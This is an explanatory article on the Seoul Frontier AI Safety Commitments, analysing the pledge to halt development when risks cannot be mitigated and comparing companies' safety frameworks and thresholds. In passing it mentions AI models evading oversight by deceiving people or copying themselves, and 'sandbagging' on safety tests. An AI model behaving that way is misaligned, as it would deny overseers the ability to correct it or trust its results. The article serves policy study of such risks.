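# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments' pledge to halt when risks cannot be mitigated

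## The Seoul summit, the signatories and the terms they used

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, are a set of voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, which hosted the summit together, obtained and announced the promises. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the severe risks of its most advanced models, at what level it would call those risks intolerable, and what it does when a model reaches that level. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces all eight numbered paragraphs. The halt pledge, which is not legally binding, is the last sentence of the fourth paragraph and goes further than the other commitments. In it,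 the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the levels they have set.

### Who signed

The original sixteen come from six countries, and four more companies joined nine months later.

| Country | Agreed on 21 May 2024 | Joined by 7 February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
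| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The late additions appeared when officials updated the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the web page that lists the signatories. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, named the four companies the same day. NVIDIA mainly designs the chips on which other companies train their models, Magic works on automating programming, MiniMax makes chatbots that play characters, and 01.AI specialises in open-source language models. MiniMax and 01.AI raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose free model had just sent NVIDIA's share price down, was not on the list.

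A signatory's country matters because the companies promised to take advice on their thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters.

### What the words mean

The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, and they limited every promise to such models or systems. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so a company whose models trail the leaders' may have none that the halt pledge covers.

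The commitments did not define severe risk. Ministers at the summit gave two examples, recorded in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). One is a model that gives meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Anthropic had already put rough numbers on a similar idea in a policy published in September 2023. It counted an event as catastrophic if an AI model directly caused harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the event would not have happened otherwise (Anthropic, 2023).

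Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives an example that helps explain the remaining terms. Suppose a chatbot could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, as an expert adviser would. A company might set its threshold, the level at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless adequately mitigated, at the point where a malicious user with that coaching has a substantial chance of success. This is a capability threshold because it describes something the model can do. A company could also set a limit on expected harm, such as a maximum yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack. The signatories left themselves free to choose between these approaches.

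Nobody can test directly whether a model has crossed Karnofsky's line, because that would mean having novices build weapons. Testers use easier substitutes, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is probably well short of the line, but one that does well may or may not have crossed it. Karnofsky therefore suggests that companies leave a buffer and act when a model is near the line.

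A mitigation, or safeguard, is anything that lowers the risk. In this case the company needs one safeguard that reliably stops determined users from getting the dangerous advice out of the chatbot, and another that makes it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model itself. The residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and the pledge to halt depends on it. A model that could help someone make a weapon does not trigger the pledge if its developer judges that the safeguards prevent people from getting that help.

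Obtaining "the model itself" means obtaining its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. People can get the weights by stealing them, or by downloading them if the developer publishes them, as Meta does with its Llama models. The UK government pointed out in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights.

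The weights are also why the companies promised to stop developing a model and not only to stop deploying it. Deploying a model means selling access to the public or giving it to the company's own staff, while developing it means training and improving it. A company can keep a dangerous model off the market and still have the weights on its servers, where they could be stolen. Anthropic's 2023 policy separated "deployment risks", which come from using a model, from "containment risks", which come from possessing one. It prescribed different safeguards for each, and whether training could continue depended on the containment measures.

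### Where the idea came from

Karnofsky calls promises like this "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain capability, then certain mitigations must be in place, and the company delays release or further development until they are. Much of the thinking came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and from ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests models for dangerous capabilities. They called the resulting document a responsible scaling policy.

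Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at level 2, for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet meet the safety requirements of the next level. It had not yet written the requirements for level 4, but promised to define that level before training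 a level 3 model.

A week later ARC Evals, now METR, set out its own version of the case in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The policy was attractive because people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on it. Someone who expected dangerous capabilities soon would expect an early pause, while someone who thought the worry overblown would expect to run some tests and carry on. This only works if the tests catch danger early without constant false alarms, and METR admitted that nobody could be sure of building such tests.

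METR also worried that cautious developers would slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested that a company could write some flexibility into its policy. If rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing them, it might in some scenarios continue scaling. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was invoking this clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It edited that passage in October 2023, after readers worried that people would take such policies as a substitute for regulation.

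By then the British government had taken up the idea. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit Britain was to hold at Bletchley Park. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Anthropic's submission, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

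On the same day the government issued *Emerging processes*, its own survey of good practice, which already contained most of the elements of the Seoul Commitments. Companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to mitigations for each one, reassess the residual risk, and prepare to pause training or restrict access if a model reached a threshold before the mitigations were ready. The government stressed that it was not requiring any of this, but at Seoul companies signed up to it.

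The Bletchley summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023, produced no such promise. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do some of that testing. Judging by the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), nine of the companies that later signed the Seoul commitments were in this group. The Seoul commitments therefore added seven companies that had not been part of the testing agreement, including the first from China, South Korea and the Gulf.

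### What the governments did at Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, chaired an online session of leaders on 21 May. Donelan and Lee Jong-Ho, the South Korean science minister, chaired the ministers' meeting the next day. The hosts secured and publicised the companies' promises, but the leaders as a group were more reserved about them. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union only "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, while in the next paragraph they "welcome" their own agreement to cooperate on safety research.

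Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union also said they would work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigations. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China joined the discussions but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Donelan said there that the companies' part was to set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models". That is narrower than the companies' pledge to halt, which also covers development.

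The companies had the same deadline. Their frameworks were due by the French summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, still listed several signatories without one well after that date. (Fourteen firms signed a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge at the summit, which is a different document.)

### First reactions

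*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government's press release of 21 May, contains a long list of endorsements gathered by the hosts, including comments from representatives of thirteen of the sixteen signatories. None of these representatives mentioned stopping anything. They spoke of best practice, transparency and responsible innovation, and Nick Clegg of Meta also mentioned the company's latest open-source model.

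Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who was leading an international scientific report on AI safety for the summit governments, welcomed in particular the commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until their developers can make them safe. He also thought it obvious that regulation would have to accompany a voluntary promise. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, likewise called the commitments a foundation for domestic regulation. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was glad to see companies agree to set out "red lines", and Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, wanted the thresholds to be interoperable across companies and countries.

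News coverage led with the halt pledge. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2024) described companies "pulling the plug" on systems whose most extreme risks they could not control. It added that the industry had made lofty, non-binding promises before, including a set the White House brokered in 2023. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Geoffrey Cain, an author who writes about Chinese surveillance, as saying that voluntary pledges would not solve such a large problem.

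Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but in late April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to provide access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough given this, and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

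The fullest criticism came from people the magazine interviewed for *AI Seoul Summit review*. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared AI with medicines, which a regulator can keep off the market. Under a voluntary system, he argued, the companies have all the leverage because they can walk away, and a government that waits too long may end up with rules that industry has already written. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data went further and called self-regulation a classic way for powerful industries to stave off mandatory regulation.

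Jamie Moles, a manager at the security firm ExtraHop, did not trust politicians to regulate AI well and preferred that the companies' leaders state publicly what they would do. But the commitments did not impress him, since OpenAI had just disbanded its team on long-term risks. He wanted companies to show concrete cases in which they had slowed or stopped development.

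## What the pledge to halt requires, clause by clause

Recognising the kind of case Jamie Moles asked for requires knowing exactly what the companies promised. The halt pledge uses terms from the surrounding paragraphs, so the table paraphrases all eight paragraphs, following AGORA's copy.

| Paragraph | What each company undertakes to do |
| --- | --- |
| I | Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
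| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them, and check whether a model has crossed one or is close |
| III | Explain how it will choose and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased weights |
| IV | Set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and halt if mitigations cannot keep the risk below it |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
| VI | Give people the responsibility and resources to carry out paragraphs I to V |
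| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, leaving out some dangerous or commercially sensitive details |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part, if they do, in assessing its models and its compliance |

### Who sets the threshold and who measures the risk

Each company sets its own thresholds. Paragraph II is worded impersonally (the risks "would be deemed intolerable"), but *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, changes the phrase to "deemed by it", meaning by the company. That must be right, since the paragraph gives the decision to nobody else. The company need not follow the advice of its home government or the other "trusted actors" it consults, but it should explain how it arrived at its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The examples may be the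 most useful part for outsiders, who can compare a later model with them.

A note at the end of the commitments lets companies base thresholds on capabilities, expected harm, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. It says that assessing whether a model has breached a threshold "should be possible", but not who should be able to do so. Seven months earlier, the UK government's *Emerging processes* had recommended a stricter approach, in which companies would choose tests specific enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had met a threshold.

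The company also measures the risk. Paragraph I asks it to consider the results of independent testers and governments "as appropriate". But under the middle sentence of paragraph IV, companies go ahead only "if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", and "they" refers to the companies. The word "would" makes this assessment a forecast, because the company has to judge before a release how its safeguards will hold up afterwards.

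The halt pledge is firmer than the sentences before it. In those, the companies promise to set out processes they "intend to follow", whereas here they "commit" not to develop or deploy a model or system at all. The pledge also omits the words "they assess", which appear in the previous sentence. It applies if mitigations "cannot be applied" to keep the risks below the thresholds, which could be read as a question of fact. On that reading, a company that carried on when no safeguard would work has broken its promise, even if it believed one would. But the commitments appoint nobody else to establish the fact, so in practice the company judges this too.

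The word "cannot" is open to interpretation. A safeguard might exist but cost more than the model will earn, or it might need two more years of research. A company that counts such safeguards as unavailable will halt sooner than one that expects to solve every problem eventually.

### "In the extreme" and "develop or deploy"

The halt pledge opens with "In the extreme", which could be an extra condition or a description of running out of mitigations. Under the first reading, a company with a model over the threshold could argue that its case was not extreme enough. The second reading fits better, because the sentence goes on to state its own condition. Freshfields also left the phrase out of its summary, though the UK government's press release refers to "the most extreme circumstances".

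*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the pledge to halt as a strong pre-commitment which ensures that preventing emergencies comes before commercial pressure to deploy. A company that kept the pledge would act this way, but "ensures" seems too strong to me for a voluntary promise with no mechanism behind it.

The commitments define neither "develop" nor "deploy". *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the lack of anything on internal deployment as a shortcoming, since a lot of the risk may come from companies using their own models to build better ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal deployment from development, the stage before a system is in operation. They also note that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions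 of models, which comply with any request. If "deploy" meant only release to customers, staff use of such a version could count as neither developing nor deploying, and the pledge would not cover it.

There are good reasons to read "deploy" as including internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that several enacted and proposed US state laws, among them the Colorado AI Act, define deploying a system as using it, and argued that this can reasonably include internal use. The UK government had already listed internal use as a small-scale form of deployment in *Emerging processes*. Companies may still choose narrower wording in their own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon 25% for its policy on pausing development, because Amazon promised only not to deploy and left it unclear whether that covered internal use.

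"Develop" raises a different problem, because a company often discovers what a model can do only after training it, when the only development left to stop is further training. Developers also use further training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so a literal ban would prevent the company from making the model safer. A sensible reading exempts work on mitigations, although a company could then label much of its ordinary research as mitigation work.

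### The definition of frontier AI and the right to revise

The pledge covers only frontier models, and which models count as frontier changes over time. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that an earlier British definition referred to "today's most advanced models" and that the Seoul version dropped "today's". So if a company halts a model in March because it cannot make it safe, and its rivals have much stronger models by December, the pledge no longer covers the halted model because it no longer matches the most advanced ones. Yet it would help a terrorist just as much as before. Probably nobody intended this. The pledge also never covers a specialised model that only designs proteins, because the definition requires a general-purpose one.

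Under a revision clause in the preamble, the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting three broad outcomes "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. The outcomes are managing risks effectively, being accountable and being transparent. Each company promises to publish an update with its reasons if it changes its approach.

On a narrow reading, this lets a company revise its thresholds and tests, but the company remains bound by the halt pledge. On a broad reading, the halt pledge is itself one of the approaches, since it is in paragraph IV, and a company could replace it with something else that it considers effective. The words in brackets favour the broad reading. Even on the narrow reading, a company could raise a threshold after a model had reached it. It would have to explain the change publicly, but it would not have to give notice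 or persuade anyone.

Some endorsers of the commitments welcomed this flexibility in the UK government's press release. Anna Makanju of OpenAI was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches as the science advances, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised the room for change.

### The rule in symbols

Let company *c* set a threshold *T* for some severe risk. Let *M* be a package of mitigations, and let *A* be the set of all packages that the company can apply to model *m*. The company estimates *R(m, M)*, the residual risk of *m* under *M*. The pledge then comes to this:

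*c* may proceed if *R(m, M)* < *T* for at least one *M* in *A*.

*c* must stop if *R(m, M)* ≥ *T* for every *M* in *A*.

A company with several thresholds needs one package that satisfies all of them. For a capability threshold, the company has to judge whether its safeguards are adequate for a model with that capability, since *T* is not a number in the same sense.

In practice a company would search for a suitable *M* by trial and error. Koessler and colleagues write that the standard procedure in other industries is to estimate the risk, compare it with the threshold and, if it is too high, add safety measures and repeat. AI companies' frameworks have a similar structure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they commonly require companies to test capabilities before mitigation, then analyse the residual risk or make a safety case, a structured argument that the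 system is safe enough.

The pledge differs from rules in older industries mainly in who controls the terms. In British nuclear regulation, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and the operator cannot choose another figure. Under the Seoul Commitments, the company chooses *T*, estimates *R*, and largely determines what is in *A* through its own spending. It can also revise its approach to each.

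Setting *T* in advance is still useful. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that a threshold can prevent this. But a threshold also gives companies more incentive to produce a low estimate of *R*, which is easy when the estimate depends on judgement. They suggest that regulators could check the figures, or require companies to have different assessors estimate each step of an attack, but the Seoul Commitments require neither.

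### An invented example

Suppose a company has a model that can help novices make a biological weapon. The company sets *T* at 10 in 100,000, meaning the model must add less than this to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack. All the figures here are invented.

If anyone could use the model without safeguards, the added risk would be 50 in 100,000. On a hosted service, where the model stays on the company's computers, filters would stop nearly all dangerous requests, and misuse by customers would add only 3 in 100,000. Misuse by the company's staff would add 1, and the possibility of someone stealing the weights would add 2 if security is strong and 15 if it is weak.

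| Activity | Added risk with strong security | Added risk with weak security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted release with filters | 3 + 2 = 5, allowed | 3 + 15 = 18, forbidden |
| Open release of the weights | 50, forbidden | 50, forbidden |
| Internal use by staff | 1 + 2 = 3, allowed | 1 + 15 = 16, forbidden if "deploy" includes internal use |
| Further training, with no other use | 2, allowed for now | 15, forbidden |

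With strong security, the company can sell access to the model but cannot publish it, because the filters would not protect a downloaded copy. Strictly speaking, the middle sentence of paragraph IV rules out the open release. The halt pledge does not apply, because it concerns models that a company must not develop or deploy "at all", and this company has a safe way to deploy.

Further training is allowed only "for now" because it may make the model more capable, which could raise every figure in the table. The same applies to giving a released model new tools or internet access, and the UK government suggested a fresh risk assessment after such changes. If customers find a way around the filters, the company has to repair the filters or withdraw the service.

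If the company's security is weak and cannot be improved, every row is over the threshold, so the halt pledge applies in full and the company must stop both training and selling the model. The risk of theft is still 15 after the halt, because the pledge does not require the company to delete the weights. A company could therefore halt completely and remain above its own threshold.

The company could also get its hosted release approved without improving its security, though the model would be no safer on the day of its release. It could raise *T* to 20 and publish its reasons. It could count only attacks within twelve months. Koessler and colleagues think this period may suit the business cycle, but they warn that it would miss biological weapons that take several years to develop. Or the company could count a security upgrade that it expects to finish next year as a mitigation it can apply.

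### What the commitments leave open

The pledge sets no deadline for a company to decide whether mitigations will work once its model reaches a threshold, and no minimum length for a halt.

The pledge has no rule for restarting either. Yoshua Bengio spoke of halting models "until" they are safe, which is a reasonable inference, but he added the word "until" himself. The formal rule suggests that a company may resume as soon as it finds a package of mitigations that it judges will bring *R* below *T*. *Coordinated Pausing* is more explicit. It proposes that a developer pause when its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, that other developers pause related work when they learn of the discovery, and that they all resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

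A company also does not have to announce that it has halted. In paragraph VII, companies promise public transparency on "implementation", which arguably includes a halt, but they may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Information about a dangerous unreleased model could easily qualify on both counts. Companies should still share more with trusted actors "as appropriate", but outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company halted a model because of its risks or dropped it because it was too expensive to run.

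Finally, no independent body judges whether a company has kept the pledge. Under paragraph VIII, a company explains how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its compliance, so it could satisfy the paragraph by saying that they do not. Other dangerous fields have stricter oversight, even before a product reaches the market. In the United States, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a laboratory needs a certificate from the health department before it may possess Ebola virus.

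The best argument for leaving so much open in 2024 is that nobody knew how to fill in the details. The UK government had written in *Emerging processes* that the science of testing was too young for a fixed set of tests to detect every risk reliably. A month after Seoul, Koessler and colleagues recommended that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improved. A company could notify its board or run more tests when a model crossed a threshold. If the estimate of *R* is bad, a strict rule can stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

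*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argued that releasing early and improving later, as companies do with AI products, might be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. Britain's AI Safety Institute seems to have taken a similar view. It invited submissions on how companies could develop and improve their safety frameworks, including drafts from the signatories, for a conference planned to follow a November 2024 meeting in San Francisco. In February 2025, when the frameworks were due, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) still described them as "novel and rapidly developing".

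*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* is ambivalent about the result. It describes the promise as perhaps the best possible short of every company committing to a specific policy, but notes that where the thresholds are set and whether the mitigations are adequate are both crucial and hard to write commitments about.

This defence works well for *T* and *R*, which depend on difficult science, but less well for the missing duty to report. A company does not need a better test for biological risk to tell its government that it has stopped training a model. *Emerging processes* had already recommended that companies inform the authorities when a model met a threshold, and again before deploying it, once they had applied mitigations and reassessed the risk. The signatories could have adopted that recommendation at Seoul.

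## The thresholds each company published

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table below gives one threshold from each framework. Where possible, it is the threshold for biological weapons, which every framework except Cohere's covered in some form. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "R&D" for research and development. The rows from Meta downwards are based on METR's December 2025 comparison, so they may miss changes those nine companies made in 2026.

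| Company | Version | Risks covered | Example of a threshold | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated R&D | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make catastrophic weapons | Capability, plus a rate of progress for R&D |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Capability, two levels |
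| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI R&D and misalignment | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" (version 3.0) | Capability tied to expected harm |
| Meta | As of December 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios | Capability tied to an outcome |
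| Microsoft | As of December 2025 | CBRN; cyber; advanced autonomy | Helps someone with a science education to make a known weapon, or an expert to make a new one | Capability, four levels |
| Amazon | As of December 2025 | CBRN; cyber; automated AI R&D | Has capabilities that could cause severe public safety risks | Capability |
| xAI | As of December 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber; loss of control | Quantitative thresholds for both kinds of risk | Mainly benchmark scores |
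| Magic | As of December 2025 | Cyber; AI R&D; autonomous replication; biological weapons | Enables a non-expert to synthesise a viable pandemic agent | Capability, plus benchmark scores |
| G42 | As of December 2025 | Biological weapons; cyber | Enables someone with introductory biology to develop a biological weapon | Capability |
| NVIDIA | As of December 2025 | Cyber; CBRN; persuasion; unlawful discrimination at scale | Risk category depends on capabilities, intended use and autonomy | Risk category |
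| Cohere | As of December 2025 | Malicious use; harmful outputs | No capability threshold | None |
| Naver | As of December 2025 | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | No capability threshold | None |

Only six of the twelve frameworks covered AI that speeds up AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's framework covered two kinds of misuse but did not address a model escaping human control, one of the two examples of severe risk that ministers gave at Seoul.

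### Kinds of threshold

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. These thresholds define when a company should start worrying about *R*, in the notation of the previous section, but not how safe a model must be once its developer has added safeguards. The companies are much vaguer about that. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google requires an "acceptable level" of residual risk and says that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Neither puts a number on *T*, the probability of disaster that it would refuse to exceed.

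Google comes closest to a threshold based on expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. For example, an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people adds 1,000 expected deaths. But the wording that METR quotes gives no figure for how much added harm is too much, so in practice Google has to judge what a model can do, much as the other companies do.

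METR singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, standard tests that produce a score. xAI's framework outlines the "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" that it "may utilize", wording that leaves the company room to use others. Magic also describes dangerous capability levels in words, calls them illustrative, and promises to develop detailed tests for them before it deploys frontier coding models.

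A score is easier to check than a description, since anyone with access to the model and the test can reproduce it. But a test measures the danger only indirectly. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance and required a sixfold buffer, so that a model would trigger the tests well before further scaling made it dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. That probably improved the assessments, but outsiders now have to evaluate an argument instead of looking up a score.

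NVIDIA assigns a model to a risk category according to its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. Two companies using the same model for different purposes could therefore put it in different categories, which the Seoul Commitments allow. Cohere's framework is further from what ministers had in mind, as the risks it covers include malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. Most of these harms, though real, are not catastrophes of the kind the other frameworks describe.

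Capability thresholds will probably remain the most common type, because regulators now ask for them. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

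### How much help is too much

Most of the biological thresholds concern how much a model helps someone, so they depend on who that person is and what help was available before. Anthropic's first threshold concerns people with something like an undergraduate science degree, and G42's concerns people with only introductory biology. Magic's sounds similar but requires more, because a non-expert must be able to synthesise a viable pandemic agent with the model's help, and a model could give a great deal of useful advice without making that possible.

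Microsoft's framework has the finest gradations. A model is at the low level if it provides only public information, and at the medium level if it gives an expert some help with a known weapon. At the high level, it meaningfully helps a person with a science education make a known weapon, or an expert make a new one. At the critical level, it meaningfully helps an expert make a highly dangerous new weapon, or significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill.

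The baseline matters just as much. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. Microsoft's low level refers to information that is "already publicly available", without giving a date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an amateur had a 1% chance of making a weapon in 2021, and each of five successive models raised the chance by two percentage points. The fifth model would raise the chance from 1% to 11% compared with 2021, but by only two points compared with what its predecessor already offered the public, so no single model would look very dangerous under the second comparison. OpenAI's fixed baseline avoids this problem, at least for its threshold for novices.

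### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of the three categories it tracks. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical capability creates a new kind of threat.

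| Category | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting the software flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
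| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have them during development, so Critical is the relevant threshold for the pledge not to develop.

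The thresholds are specific by the standards of these frameworks, but several words still require judgement, such as "many" in the Critical cyber threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply that threshold to Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical capability, based on its own tests and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded after further tests that the model met the threshold. The wording was clear enough for OpenAI to conclude that its own model had crossed the threshold, which is some evidence that a threshold written in words can work.

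The first version of the framework, from 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that the bottom two levels had little practical effect, since every decent model was at least Medium and everyone agreed that Medium models could be released. But it argues that they helped people think about how dangerous different models were. This seems partly right. METR notes that OpenAI rated its 2024 models o1-preview and o1-mini as Medium because they could help experts plan to reproduce known biological threats. Under the current version, readers would learn only that the models were below High. OpenAI can still add a warning in words, as it did when it described an early version of its deep research tool as "on the cusp" of helping novices.

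Version 2 also removed persuasion from the framework. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead handle it through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Five other risks became "research categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently, and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on safety tests.

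Further changes are likely. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that day, cited two developments that had shown the growing risks, the evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra.

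OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European code. The company still bases its definitions of the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework.

### Google's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul Commitments. The company's *Frontier Safety* page lists three later versions, from February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026.

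Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. At these levels, a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set each level, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. For example, if the most plausible route to a biological attack required a model that could correct an amateur's laboratory mistakes, general knowledge of biology would not be enough to reach the level.

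Google has critical levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and development. It added the manipulation level in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, so the two companies disagree about whether this risk belongs in a safety framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a model that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing extra expected harm on a severe scale. This level seems harder to measure than a threshold for hacking, because someone would have to decide which situations have high stakes and how large a change in beliefs is substantial.

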